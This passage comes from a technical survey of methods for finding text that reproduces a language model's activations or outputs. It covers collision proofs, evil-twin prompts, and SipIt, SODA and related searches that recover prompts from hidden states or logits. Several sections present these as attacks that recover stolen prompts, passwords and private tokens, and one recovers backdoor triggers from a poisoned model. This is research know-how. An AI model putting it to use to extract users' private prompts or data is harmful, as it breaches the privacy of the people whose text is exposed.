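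The evidence for ADAPT's design also has gaps. The diagnostic tests show weaknesses in GCG, but no test removes ADAPT's parts one at a time, so the gain could come mostly from the 5,000 starting tokens, the groups, the model-sampled swaps or the extra tests. The baselines used default settings, while ADAPT used settings chosen by its designers, and the paper mentions no separate set of latents for tuning them. All the results come from one model and one family of autoencoders.

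### Other ways out

If a good single swap exists but the search never tests it, more candidates or more starts can help, and extra steps may not. *ContextBench* found no benefit from longer runs in its search for backdoor triggers, so it used 50 steps per run and used the remaining computation for more runs. In Słowikowski and Majewski's continuous search for hidden prompts, extra steps never corrected a wrongly recovered token, but a longer list of candidates could.

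To find patterns that need several tokens at once, the search has to change more than one token per step. EPO's restarts don't do this. The two extensions of EPO in *ContextBench* do it by rewriting much of a string with a language model, and they performed slightly better than plain EPO. The 2024 adaptation of EPO to SAE latents used a method that takes less compute. Each candidate changed about one and a half tokens on average beyond the usual one, and a tenth of the candidates also moved a token to a different position.

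ADAPT's main loop changes one token at a time, so only its first stage can build a pattern of several tokens. That stage can find "Wonder Woman" if it keeps a string ending in "Wonder" until the model proposes "Woman". But it selects strings by their activation, so if "Wonder" alone doesn't activate the latent, that string is no more likely to be kept than thousands of others. Patterns whose second token is an unlikely continuation are even harder to find, because the model will rarely propose that token.

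## Different strings with almost identical activations

More than one string may reach the target activation. This matters most when a researcher wants to recover the prompt that produced the activation, because a match identifies the prompt only if no other string matches as well. Two different strings form an exact collision if their activations are identical, and a near-collision if their activations differ slightly. Exact collisions between whole hidden states are so improbable that researchers can usually ignore them. The frequency of near-collisions depends on the target, the layer and how the difference is measured.

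### Why exact collisions are improbable

Some steps inside a transformer map different vectors to the same result. The rescaling operation, for example, removes differences in length. But a model receives only the vectors of token strings, and there are finitely many strings up to a given length. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost surely have different hidden states relies on this. It keeps two prompts fixed and treats the weights as the variable:

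1. Let r(s, θ) be the last layer's hidden state at the last token of prompt s, in a model with weights θ. For two different prompts s and s′, define D(θ) = ‖r(s, θ) − r(s′, θ)‖². The prompts collide exactly when D(θ) = 0.
2. D is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that a convergent power series describes it around every point. Polynomials, exponentials and GPT-2's activation function have this property, and adding, multiplying or nesting such functions preserves it.
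3. A real-analytic function is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. For example, x² + y² − 1 is zero on a circle, which has no area.
4. A single setting of the weights with D > 0 rules out that D is zero everywhere. If the prompts end in different tokens, one can choose weights that make the last hidden state just the token's embedding plus a vector for its position. If they differ earlier, one can make an attention head copy the first differing token to the last position.
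5. Training starts from random weights, typically Gaussian ones, and the chance that they fall in a set with no volume is zero. This holds for all pairs of prompts at once, because there are finitely many pairs.
6. A step of gradient descent stretches and bends the space of weights but almost nowhere flattens it. It therefore can't push a region of positive volume onto the weights where prompts collide, and the probability stays zero after any finite number of steps.

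The proof covers gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1, on the full data or on batches. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to every layer and to optimizers such as Adam, but leaves out gradient clipping and low-precision updates, which are common. Both proofs also treat weights as real numbers with unlimited precision. A computer stores only finitely many values, so the theorem is strong evidence about a real model but not a guarantee.

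Each known exception breaks one of the steps. If two tokens have identical embeddings, swapping one for the other never changes a hidden state. Someone could also give two positions the same position vector and tune the remaining weights to hide the difference. Random initialization produces neither case, but an engineer could create either deliberately.

Step 3 fails for functions with a kink, such as max(0, x), which is zero on half the line but not everywhere. The proof therefore does not rule out collisions in models with such activation functions, though collisions are not inevitable there. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 widely used models, including GPT-2, Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that all of them use real-analytic activation functions. The proof also does not cover rounding, which maps a range of values to one number.

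The theorem is about whole hidden states, so it doesn't rule out identical activations on smaller targets. For example, any two texts that leave an SAE latent off both give that latent an activation of zero.

### Looking for collisions in real models

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, the Pile and Python code, and compared the last-token hidden states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs. They set the collision threshold at a Euclidean distance of 10⁻⁶. No pair came close to it in any layer of the models they tested, which included three sizes each of GPT-2 and Gemma 3. The table shows the smallest distances for four other models.

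| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Even the smallest distance is 1,000 times the threshold. The last-layer figures are reliable only to within an order of magnitude, because another table in the same paper gives different values, 1.274 for Llama and 1.136 for Mistral.

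Random pairs of texts are an easy test, since most have little in common. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore took the ten prompts with the smallest distances, added each token in the vocabulary to them in turn, and compared the results. Again they found no collisions. They report 343 billion pairs per model, which fits Gemma 3, whose vocabulary gives about 34 billion pairs per prompt. But the same calculation for GPT-2 gives about 13 billion in total.

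In a smaller test on GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues added 1,000 different tokens to each of 100 prompts. The smallest distance between two continuations, averaged over the prompts, rose from 1.85 in the first layer to 4.64 in the last. Hidden states also get longer with depth, and when von Strauss divided the distances by the average length of the hidden states in each layer, they stayed roughly constant. A late layer is therefore a better target if the error in the activation has a fixed size, such as the error from rounding to a fixed number of decimals, but it has little advantage if the error grows with the length of the hidden state.

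### How much room there is

Because the theorem sets no minimum distance between two prompts' activations, the distance could be 10⁻³⁰, which no computation with ordinary precision would detect. A simple count illustrates the distances to expect, but it assumes that hidden states are spread evenly, which they are not.

Suppose N strings have activations spread evenly through a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Each activation then has a volume of 1/N to itself, and a small cube of that volume has sides of

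N^(−1/d)

This is the spacing between neighbours as a share of the full range. Of N strings, about N × 0.01^d have activations in a cube with sides of 0.01 around a target. The results below are for the 10⁴⁷ strings of ten GPT-2 tokens.

| Dimensions of the target | Relative spacing | Strings in a cube with sides of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (whole hidden state) | 0.87 | 10⁻¹⁴⁸⁹ |
| 20 | 0.0045 | 10⁷ |
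| 1 (one neuron or direction) | 10⁻⁴⁷ | 10⁴⁵ |

A target of one number therefore has a huge number of matches, many of them exact at the precision computers use. A 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values, and there are about 2.5 billion two-token strings, so on average more than 38,000 of these strings share each value. So finding a text that brings a neuron to exactly 3.2 gives almost no information about which text produced the original 3.2.

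For a whole hidden state, by contrast, the estimate implies that a random point in the cube has almost no chance of having a string nearby. A state that came from real text has its own string at distance zero and, on this estimate, no other string close to it. A steered state, the kind that Mishra and colleagues study, may have no string that produces it exactly. The spacing between strings shrinks slowly as they get longer. With 768 dimensions, it falls to 0.01 only at about 327 tokens.

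The middle row is there because hidden states do not use all their dimensions equally. For the 1,000 continuations of each prompt in GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues estimated an intrinsic dimension (roughly the number of independent ways the states vary) of between 16 and 21 in every layer. Only the last token varied in that experiment. Ten free tokens probably span more dimensions, so the figure of 20 is likely to overstate how crowded the states are.

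The assumption of even spread fails most clearly for strings that are nearly the same. The closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues inspected in Llama and Mistral were almost identical pieces of Python code that typically differed only in blank lines at the end. One Mistral pair differed by a single newline and had a last-layer distance of 1.146. They found no clearly different texts that were comparably close. Confusing two such strings would do little harm to someone trying to read a stolen prompt, although the result would fail the exact-match test.

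### Near-collisions in practice

Whether two states can be told apart depends on the distance between them relative to the error in the target. If the two closest states in a set are a distance m apart, a target with an error smaller than m/2 is still nearest to the state of its own prompt. An error of m/2 or more can leave the target equally close to another prompt's state, or closer to it. Von Strauss proves that m/2 is the exact limit for a finite set of prompts. For the Llama distances in the table, the limit is 0.0005 in the first layer and 0.31 in the last.

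Von Strauss measured last-token states in Llama-3 and Qwen models on film reviews and web text, and counted near-collisions, or pairs of states within a given distance of each other, at tolerances of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at full precision, appreciable numbers of near-collisions appeared only at 10⁻² and only in the early layers, and they had disappeared by the middle of the model.

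Rounding the hidden states can make two prompts' states identical. Von Strauss rounded each entry to one of 2ᵇ evenly spaced levels, where b is the number of bits. If the levels are δ apart, rounding moves a state with d entries by at most √d · δ/2, so it can't merge two prompts as long as δ < m/√d, where m is the smallest distance between the states of any two prompts. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries per state, so δ must be smaller than m/64. There were no exact collisions with 8 bits, but there were 1,713 colliding pairs with 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers, where the states have larger norms and δ is therefore larger.

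Nikolaou and colleagues rounded a model's weights to 4 or 8 bits, which caused no collisions in their test and made the smallest last-layer distances 1.5 to 5 times larger. Rounding the hidden states has a different effect because it discards the digits that distinguish two prompts. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different model that still computes its hidden states with finer precision.

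Prompt length also affects how close two states can be. When von Strauss divided the distance between two states by the number of tokens in which the prompts differ, the smallest ratios fell as the prompts grew longer. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) gives a theoretical reason in an extreme case. It proves that some pairs of sequences that differ only in a repeated last token have final states that come arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer. Eventually the difference is smaller than the computer's precision, and the paper also measures the effect in Gemma 7B. This does not contradict the theorem, because the distance never reaches zero in exact arithmetic, but it does show that a sample of ordinary text can miss the worst cases. In the samples of Nikolaou and colleagues, the smallest distance in GPT-2 rose with length at first and then levelled off.

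Specially chosen pairs of strings can also have close activations at moderate lengths. *TIDE* (2026) compares sentences that differ in one token, where its theory predicts the model will confuse the two tokens. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance between the sentences' hidden states stayed small through almost all layers and grew only in the last few. These pairs are the most likely to mislead a search, since it changes one token at a time and the swap would barely change the loss.

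Cosine similarity can make different hidden states look almost identical. *Prometheus Mind* (2026), which describes a memory system for language models, reports a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the hidden states for "wife" and "brother", and 0.98 between those for "Paris" and "London". Yet the model continues "My wife is" and "My brother is" differently. Three components shared by the relationship words account for 86% of the variance and dominate the cosine. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 are still 14% of that length apart, so the states differ clearly by Euclidean distance. A search that maximizes the cosine with a whole hidden state could therefore score 0.99 with the wrong word.

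Averaging activations over positions can make different strings even harder to tell apart. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports a cosine of about 1.000 between the averaged states of almost any two words, even random pairs. This happened because the first token's activation is so large that it dominates the average, and leaving out that position solved the problem. In a search, a loss on such an average would be near its minimum from the start and give no useful guidance. A researcher can check for this by computing the loss for a few unrelated strings before starting the search.

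### Evil twins

Two prompts can also produce nearly the same output. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for strings that are unreadable to people but affect a model much as a given ordinary prompt does. They call these strings evil twins. To compare two prompts, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions of answers:

d(p*‖p) = average of [log P(x | p*) − log P(x | p)]

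Here p* is the original prompt, p is the candidate, and the average is over answers x that the model gives to p*. The divergence is zero only if every answer is as likely under p as under p*.

The search needed only 100 answers to the original prompt, not the prompt itself. The terms that contain p* are the same for every candidate, so minimizing the estimated divergence means finding the prompt that makes the 100 answers most probable. Melamed and colleagues ran this search with GCG on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. They started either from arbitrary tokens or from GPT-4's guess at the prompt, based on the 100 answers.

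| Original prompt | Divergence of GPT-4's guess | Divergence of the evil twin |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| Create a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform | 15.9 | 1.6 |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | 19.4 | 3.7 |

The twin for the soil prompt was "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". GPT-4's guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", is much easier to read, but its effect differs more from the original's. A divergence of 3.7 means that a typical answer is about 40 times as probable under one prompt as under the other. For a divergence of 19.4, the factor is about 270 million. These factors apply to a whole answer, so the difference per token is much smaller, but the twins are only approximate substitutes.

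Across 100 prompts, the search improved on GPT-4's guess in 92% of cases when it started from that guess, but in only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. A fluency penalty made the resulting strings more readable but less similar in effect to the original prompts, and the search did better without the penalty on 70% of the prompts.

The twins often worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 twins found on Vicuna-7B to a range of models and asked GPT-4 to rate how well each response answered the original prompt, on a scale from 1 to 3. Gemini Pro received the top rating on 75 prompts, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36, compared with 71 for Vicuna-7B itself. Some of this transfer probably comes from the readable parts of the twins, since many contain words from the original prompt and any capable model that reads "aerate soil" is likely to write about aerating soil.

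The odd tokens still affect the model's output. When Melamed and colleagues replaced one token at a time with a marker for an unknown word, the output generally changed more for the twins than for the original prompts. Shuffling the tokens affected the twins less than the originals in the Pythia models, but tended to affect them more in Mistral.

An evil twin can produce output similar to the original prompt's without having nearly the same hidden states. *Intriguing properties of language models*, a George Washington University web page on a group's research, summarizes a 2025 follow-up by Melamed, McCabe and Huang that examined the activations. A simple classifier that used only a few entries of the last-token state could distinguish the optimized prompts from the natural ones with high accuracy. The researchers also converted the state at each layer into next-token predictions. In instruction-tuned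 models, the predictions for a prompt and its twin were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and became similar again near the end. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites earlier work in which machine-generated prompts and comparable natural text often took distinct paths through a model's layers.

Ordinary prompts can also lead to the same prediction from different hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues placed 10,000 Wikipedia passages before the words "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The models they tested all predicted "dog", but the smallest distance between two prompts' last-layer activations was 3.5 in Mistral-7B and 6.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. Both are larger than the smallest distances among the 100,000 unrelated texts.

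The layer of the target activation therefore determines what kind of match a search can find. A string that reproduces the model's predictions may have quite different hidden states in the middle layers, so it could be useless for studying a feature there. A match at one middle layer may not carry over to later layers, so a researcher who finds a match should also run the string through the rest of the model and compare the outputs.

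## SipIt and a continuous alternative: recovering a known prompt from its hidden states

Different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states, so a program that finds a string with exactly the same states as a prompt has found that prompt. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) distinguishes this property from the stronger one of having an inverse that a computer can feasibly find and compute. How close a search comes to such an inverse depends mostly on how many hidden states it can use. One method recovered every prompt it was tested on, using the state at every position. Recovery rates fall steeply as prompts get longer if a search has only the last state or only the model's output.

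### One position at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues turned their proof into an algorithm called SipIt (Sequential Inverse Prompt via Iterative Updates). It needs the model's weights up to some layer and that layer's hidden state at every position of the prompt. An attacker might get these states from a leaked cache, a server that several users share, or a service that returns hidden states.

SipIt works from left to right. It tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the first hidden state, keeps that token and moves to the second position. Write π for the tokens recovered so far, h*ₜ for the observed state at position t, and hₜ(π, v) for the state the model computes there when token v follows π. SipIt accepts v if

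‖hₜ(π, v) − h*ₜ‖ ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance.

Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, and the prompt "a b". To add numbers to their example, suppose the embeddings are a = (2, 0), b = (0, 2) and c = (3, 3), and a toy model's hidden state is the current token's embedding plus half of the previous token's. The program receives the states (2, 0) and (1, 2).

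| Position | Recovered so far | State if a | State if b | State if c | Observed state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (3, 3) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | a | (3, 0) | (1, 2) | (4, 3) | (1, 2) |

Only a matches at the first position and only b at the second. The program has to find the first token before it can test the second, because b produces (0, 2) at the start of a prompt but (1, 2) after a.

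This takes at most six tests, compared with up to nine if we tried every two-token prompt. For a prompt of ten GPT-2 tokens, SipIt needs at most 10 × 50,257 = 502,570 tests, while there are about 10⁴⁷ possible strings.

Trying the tokens in random order would still take about 25,000 tests per position on average. SipIt uses a gradient to try the likely ones first:

1. Put a continuous vector e at position t, after the recovered tokens, and compute the gradient of ½‖hₜ(π, e) − h*ₜ‖² with respect to e.
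2. Move e a small step against the gradient.
3. Among the tokens not yet tried at this position, test the one whose embedding is nearest to e. Accept it if its hidden state is within ε of the target. Otherwise cross it off and return to step 1.

After every 50 tests, the program also moves e onto the nearest untried embedding. PEZ also looks up the token nearest to a continuous vector, but it can return to the same wrong token repeatedly, whereas SipIt never tests a token twice at the same position. Even if the gradient is useless, SipIt finds the right token by going through the whole vocabulary, so a poor projection makes the search slower but not less accurate.

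The tolerance ε has to be at least as large as the error in the observed state, but less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states at that position. Nobody knows this distance in advance, so Nikolaou and colleagues suggest starting with a small ε and raising it only if no token passes, or setting it from the hidden states of known prompts.

### Results by model, length and layer

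The main test used 100 prompts of 20 tokens each on GPT-2 Small. Ninety were ordinary sentences and ten were random tokens.

| Method | Tokens recovered | Mean time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SipIt | 100% | 28 s |
| The same tests in random order | 100% | 3,890 s |
| PEZ | 0% | 6,133 s |

The gradient made the search about 139 times faster than trying tokens at random. PEZ used the same squared-distance loss and about 251,000 optimization steps per prompt, but it took longer than the random search and recovered nothing.

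SipIt also recovered every token in the other tests.

| Model and text | Prompts | Tokens per prompt | Mean time per prompt | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, web text from its training data | 50 | 100 | 146 s | 1.5 s |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 50 | 100 | 129 s | 1.3 s |
| GPT-2, random tokens | 50 | 100 | 107 s | 1.1 s |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit weights | 50 | 10 | 112 s | 11 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit weights | 50 | 10 | 549 s | 55 s |

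A GPT-2 token takes about as long to recover in a 100-token prompt as in a 20-token one, as expected, since SipIt handles each position separately. Recovering a token takes about five times as long in Llama as in Mistral, mainly because Llama's vocabulary is four times as large. In both models SipIt tested about 0.2% of the vocabulary per position, or roughly 60 tokens in Mistral and 270 in Llama. A random order would test half the vocabulary on average, so the gradient reduces the number of tests by a factor of more than 200. The number of tests still grows in proportion to the vocabulary.

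Nikolaou and colleagues present the 4-bit runs as evidence that SipIt tolerates errors in the observed states, but the runs show this only if a different version of the model computed the candidate states. If the same 4-bit model computed both the observed and candidate states, there was no error between them for SipIt to tolerate. With ordinary weights, the search took 73 seconds per prompt on one model and 345 on the other, again without a wrong token.

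For prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, the time needed to recover the prompt rose only slightly from the first layer to the last, although a test at the last layer has to run the whole model. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that the search needs more tests in early layers, which would offset the shorter time each test takes.

None of these tests shows how SipIt performs on prompts of thousands of tokens or on states that a server has rounded. SipIt is most likely to fail in these cases, since von Strauss found that the separation between prompts can shrink with longer contexts and coarse rounding.

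### A search that commits once

Słowikowski and Majewski also recover a prompt position by position from the hidden states in GPT-2 Small's last layer. Their search tests no real tokens until it has finished optimizing the continuous vector. At each position it works as follows:

1. Start from a vector of zeros or the embedding of a random token, and run up to K steps of the Adam optimizer to reduce the squared error between the predicted and the observed state. Stop early if the error falls below 10⁻⁴.
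2. List the C tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the final vector. Distance here means the sum of the absolute differences.
3. Run these tokens through the model in order of distance and commit to the first one that reproduces the observed state within a tolerance. If none does, commit to the nearest token anyway.

The optimizer takes smaller and smaller steps during the run and limits the size of each gradient. Without these measures, the error often spiked early and the search went in the wrong direction.

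All the prompts had ten tokens. C4 is a large collection of web pages.

| Setting | Steps K | Candidates C | Text | Prompts | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 600 | 100 | Wikipedia | 100 | 10.0% |
| Fast | 600 | 100 | C4 | 100 | 35.0% |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | C4 | 450 | 66.9% |
| High accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | C4 | 200 | 97.5% |

Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the rise from 66.9% to 97.5% to the longer candidate list, but the number of steps also doubled. In a separate test with 2,000 candidates throughout, exact match rose from about 14% at 250 steps to 84% at 2,000. Roughly 17 of the 31 points therefore seem to come from the extra steps and the rest from the longer list, although the runs used different numbers of prompts. More steps don't help with tokens that are still wrong after 2,000 steps, and the correct token in these cases typically stayed well down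 the list however long the search ran.

When all the earlier tokens are correct, the true token always reproduces the observed state, so an error means that the true token was not on the list or that a nearer token came within the tolerance. The longest list already covers a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary. A program could avoid errors caused by the true token not being on the list by testing the remaining tokens whenever none on the list passes, as SipIt in effect does.

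Słowikowski and Majewski compared both settings with the published SipIt code on the same 100 prompts from C4.

| Method | Exact match | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous search, baseline | 73% | 17.8 s |
| Continuous search, high accuracy | 96% | 30.6 s |
| SipIt | 100% | 0.65 s |

SipIt was 27 to 47 times faster than the continuous search because it tests a token after every step and stops at the first match. The continuous search keeps refining its vector even when the right token is already the nearest. It has an advantage for research, because researchers can watch how the vector approaches the right embedding and where it goes wrong.

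### Which tokens fail

Across the 450 prompts of the baseline setting, the search committed to a wrong token 542 times. In 417 of these cases (77%), the correct token began with a space. The search failed most often on "the", the comma, " and" and " of". Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to the embedding table, where frequent function words lie close together, so a small error in the vector can make a neighbour the nearest token. Names, digits and technical terms are more isolated.

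The explanation is plausible, but these counts are weak evidence for it. GPT-2 attaches the space to the word that follows, so most tokens in ordinary English begin with one. In "This weekend I plan to", four of the five tokens do. If every token were equally likely to fail, we would still expect a share similar to 77%, with the most frequent words at the top of the list of failures. Failure rates for each kind of token would settle the question.

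Some of the 542 wrong tokens were probably caused by earlier mistakes in the same prompt and not by their own embeddings. After the first wrong token, the program computes all later states from a wrong prefix, so even the correct token no longer reproduces the target. About 149 of the 450 prompts contained a mistake, and these averaged 3.6 wrong tokens each.

Słowikowski and Majewski conclude that unusual strings, such as randomly generated passwords, may be easier to recover than ordinary prose. SipIt likewise recovered random tokens faster than sentences. Nikolaou and colleagues suspect that the gradient is less useful for natural sentences because their states cluster together, while those of random sequences are more isolated.

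### Detecting an error without the original prompt

After committing to a token, the program can run it through the model and measure the remaining error, which Słowikowski and Majewski call the discrete loss. They sum this loss from the first position onward. In a batch of 2,000 prompts, the sum stayed near 10⁻¹¹, about the level of rounding error, for prompts recovered exactly. If a token was wrong, the sum jumped at that position and kept rising. By the end of the prompt, the sums for the two groups differed by about ten orders of magnitude.

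The toy model shows why the error persists. Suppose the program wrongly commits to b at the first position. Its candidates for the second position then produce (2, 1), (0, 3) and (3, 4), none of which equals the observed (1, 2). The program can therefore detect that the recovery has failed, and where, without access to the original prompt.

Słowikowski and Majewski present this signal as an advantage over SipIt, which stops only when a token reproduces the target and so leaves no error to measure. But SipIt's acceptance test makes the same comparison. If SipIt has accepted a token at every position, the recovered prompt has passed the check, and if no token passes at some position, the user knows something is wrong there.

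The signal is this clear only when the observed states are precise. If a server adds noise, even the correct prompt will show some error, and with enough noise a wrong token can fit better than the right one. Słowikowski and Majewski suggest noise as a defence but did not test it. Their experiments cover only GPT-2 Small and ten-token English prompts.

### With only the last hidden state

If only the last state is known, the program can no longer confirm one token at a time. In the toy model, an observer who sees only (1, 2) has to consider all nine two-token strings. Only "a b" produces that state, but the observer can't check its first token separately. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem also covers this case, but they leave an efficient algorithm to future work.

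Recovery rates measured from a model's output also apply indirectly to its last layer. The next-token scores, called logits, can be computed from the final hidden state at the last position and the model's weights, so any method that recovers a prompt from the full logits of one output token can also recover it from that state. This does not extend to a middle layer, because the remaining layers also need the hidden states at earlier positions.

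Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, recover prompts from logits with a method called SODA (Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam). It is a softmax relaxation, like one of the four that Poerner and colleagues tried on neurons, with a score for every token at each position and a low temperature. The loss is the distance between the output probabilities for the blended input and the observed ones. SODA adds several changes to plain gradient descent:

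- After each step it multiplies all scores by a factor slightly below 1, such as 0.9, so that older updates fade.
- It resets the optimizer's running averages every 50 steps, and starts again from new random scores every 1,500 steps.
- It leaves out a correction that Adam normally applies to its running averages.
- At each step it also runs the highest-scoring tokens through the model as a real string, and stops if their loss is zero up to rounding.

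Skapars and colleagues tested prompts of random tokens, 1,000 for each length from one to ten. The table shows the percentage that SODA recovered exactly within 100,000 steps.

| Model | Vocabulary | 1 token | 4 tokens | 6 tokens | 8 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 50,257 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 95.9 | 66.0 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 Small | 50,257 | 99.9 | 97.3 | 76.2 | 12.9 | 0.2 |
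| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 71.4 | 10.6 | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 151,936 | 99.9 | 87.2 | 35.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 151,936 | 100.0 | 74.1 | 14.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

SODA recovered two of the 1,000 ten-token prompts with GPT-2 Small. SipIt, which uses the hidden state at every position, recovered all its prompts, including random ones of 100 tokens. Larger models were not consistently harder to search. GPT-2 XL has about 18 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small but nearly the same recovery rates. The rates are much lower for the Qwen models, whose vocabulary is three times as large as GPT-2's.

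Neither Nikolaou and colleagues nor Skapars and colleagues report a recovery rate for any search from a single middle-layer state. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a trained decoder instead of search and recovers about half the tokens of 16-token Wikipedia passages from one such state.

### Why token swaps do worse here

Skapars and colleagues also ran other optimizers on the TinyStories model, with the same loss and a similar time limit. The exact-match scores, averaged over the ten lengths, were as follows.

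| Method | Exact match |
|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% |
| Plain embedding optimization | 24.6% |
| PIA, embedding optimization followed by token swaps | 19.7% |
| PEZ | 14.1% |
| GCG | 11.8% |
| ARCA | 10.1% |
| A trained decoder | 3.9% |

Trying every token in the vocabulary solves the one-token prompts, which make up a tenth of the set. Solving only these would score 10%, so GCG and ARCA recovered at best a small share of the longer prompts, even though GCG tested about 490,000 candidate strings per prompt.

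This is the reverse of the comparison by Zou and colleagues, in which GCG far outperformed PEZ at making a model write a chosen text. Many prompts can make a model write that text, but only one produces exactly the observed logits. Skapars and colleagues suggest that gradients at continuous inputs guide the search better than gradients at real tokens. But continuous inputs alone are not enough. Without the fading scores, resets and modified optimizer, SODA scored 23.4%, about the same as plain embedding optimization. With only the fading removed, it scored 20.0%.

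Recovery also depends on the kind of text. On the TinyStories model, SODA recovered 79.5% of the random prompts, 87.6% of excerpts from Reddit comments and 95.7% of excerpts from the children's stories the model was trained to write. Skapars and colleagues speculate that the logits carry more information about a prompt that resembles the training data. Random tokens are thus harder to recover from logits but faster to recover with SipIt, so how hard a password is to steal depends on whether the attacker can see logits or hidden states.

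With 100 parallel starts, SODA recovered some sentences of up to 17 tokens, but these are selected examples, so they don't show how often it succeeds. On 5,000 prompts of 15 to 24 tokens containing made-up personal data, it recovered no prompt exactly, but it did recover 139 of the roughly 20,000 private tokens in their correct positions, including nine from passwords.

SODA also recovered six backdoor triggers word for word from a 1.4-billion-parameter model, using the logits of the output that each trigger produces. *ContextBench*'s searches for multi-word passwords failed, but they targeted only a general kind of bad behaviour, not exact logits.

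### From logits to plain text

Many services reveal only the top few scores for each output token, or only the text. Skapars and colleagues varied the number of output tokens and the number of logits visible for each. They used random prompts of one to three tokens and limited the search to 1,000 steps. The table shows the percentage of exact matches.

| Visible for each output token | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
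|---|---|---|---|
| The text only | 0.7 | 9.1 | 16.7 |
| The highest logit | 1.6 | 26.1 | 69.0 |
| The 10 highest logits | 34.7 | 86.2 | 89.3 |
| The 100 highest logits | 91.8 | 97.2 | 93.3 |
| All 50,257 logits | 99.9 | 98.0 | 94.1 |

The 100 highest logits, 0.2% of the total, are nearly as useful as all of them. In the last row, the rate falls as the output gets longer. Extra output cannot make the prompt less certain, so the rate must fall because the search has to match more numbers in the same 1,000 steps.

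Different prompts can often produce the same output text. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) gives the example of "3-1" and "1+1", both of which give the answer "2". When SODA had only one token of output text, 98.2% of the strings it reported as solutions were not the original prompt. This fell to 15% with 25 tokens and to zero with 50. When SODA had at least the two highest logits for each token, it reported no false solutions.

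In theory, a large collection of output text can identify the prompt that produced it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) gave an open chat model a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's text) telling it to love a certain animal, then collected 10,000 of its answers to requests to continue a sequence of numbers. They extend the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues to output probabilities and show that, under mild conditions, only the original system prompt minimizes the expected loss on such answers.

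In 20 attempts across four animals, neither GCG nor the distribution search of Guo and colleagues produced a prompt that named the right animal. GCG's strings did predict the number sequences better than an empty system prompt, with an average loss of 0.470 against 0.523. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, optimizes 128 continuous vectors in place of the system prompt and asks the model to write them out as text. It builds this text sentence by sentence, keeping the versions with the lowest loss. SALVE named the animal in 18 of 20 attempts, typically with a paraphrase such as an assistant "with a profound love for cats". Its average loss was 0.437, while the original prompts reached 0.410, so even the best search did not reach the minimum.

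## ActGCG: matching a steered model's activations, and how the choice of target matters

Unlike the states of a stored prompt, activations produced by steering may not exactly match those of any text, and there is no original text to compare the result with. In a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zurich, Akar instead tested whether the string found makes the model behave as steering does. His method, ActGCG, uses the GCG search to find a suffix, a string placed after the user's text, that reproduces the activations of a model steered to answer in German. He also ran the search with other losses, which gives evidence on how to choose a target.

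### Building the German target

Akar built a steering vector for each of four layers from Dolly, a public collection of instructions and answers. Each vector is the average difference between the hidden states of German questions with their answers and those of the English versions, read at the second-to-last token of each text.

He had first tried Turkish, but the models were not proficient enough in it. German is the second most common language identified in the training data of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, but it makes up only 0.17% of the data, compared with 89.7% for English.

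A second recipe used English questions on both sides and varied only the language of the answer. It raised the share of German replies from 80.0% to 83.3% on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, but left it at 53.3% on Gemma-2-2B. Akar kept the first recipe.

The target comes from running the plain prompt through the model, adding α times the steering vector at every template token between the user's text and the reply, and recording the resulting states. Reply tokens would be less suitable because they vary from run to run. The vector is taken from the end of an answer, but it still works when added before the answer begins. With α = 2 and no suffix, steering at these positions made Gemma-2-2B answer 27 of 30 English test prompts in German.

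### What the loss rewards

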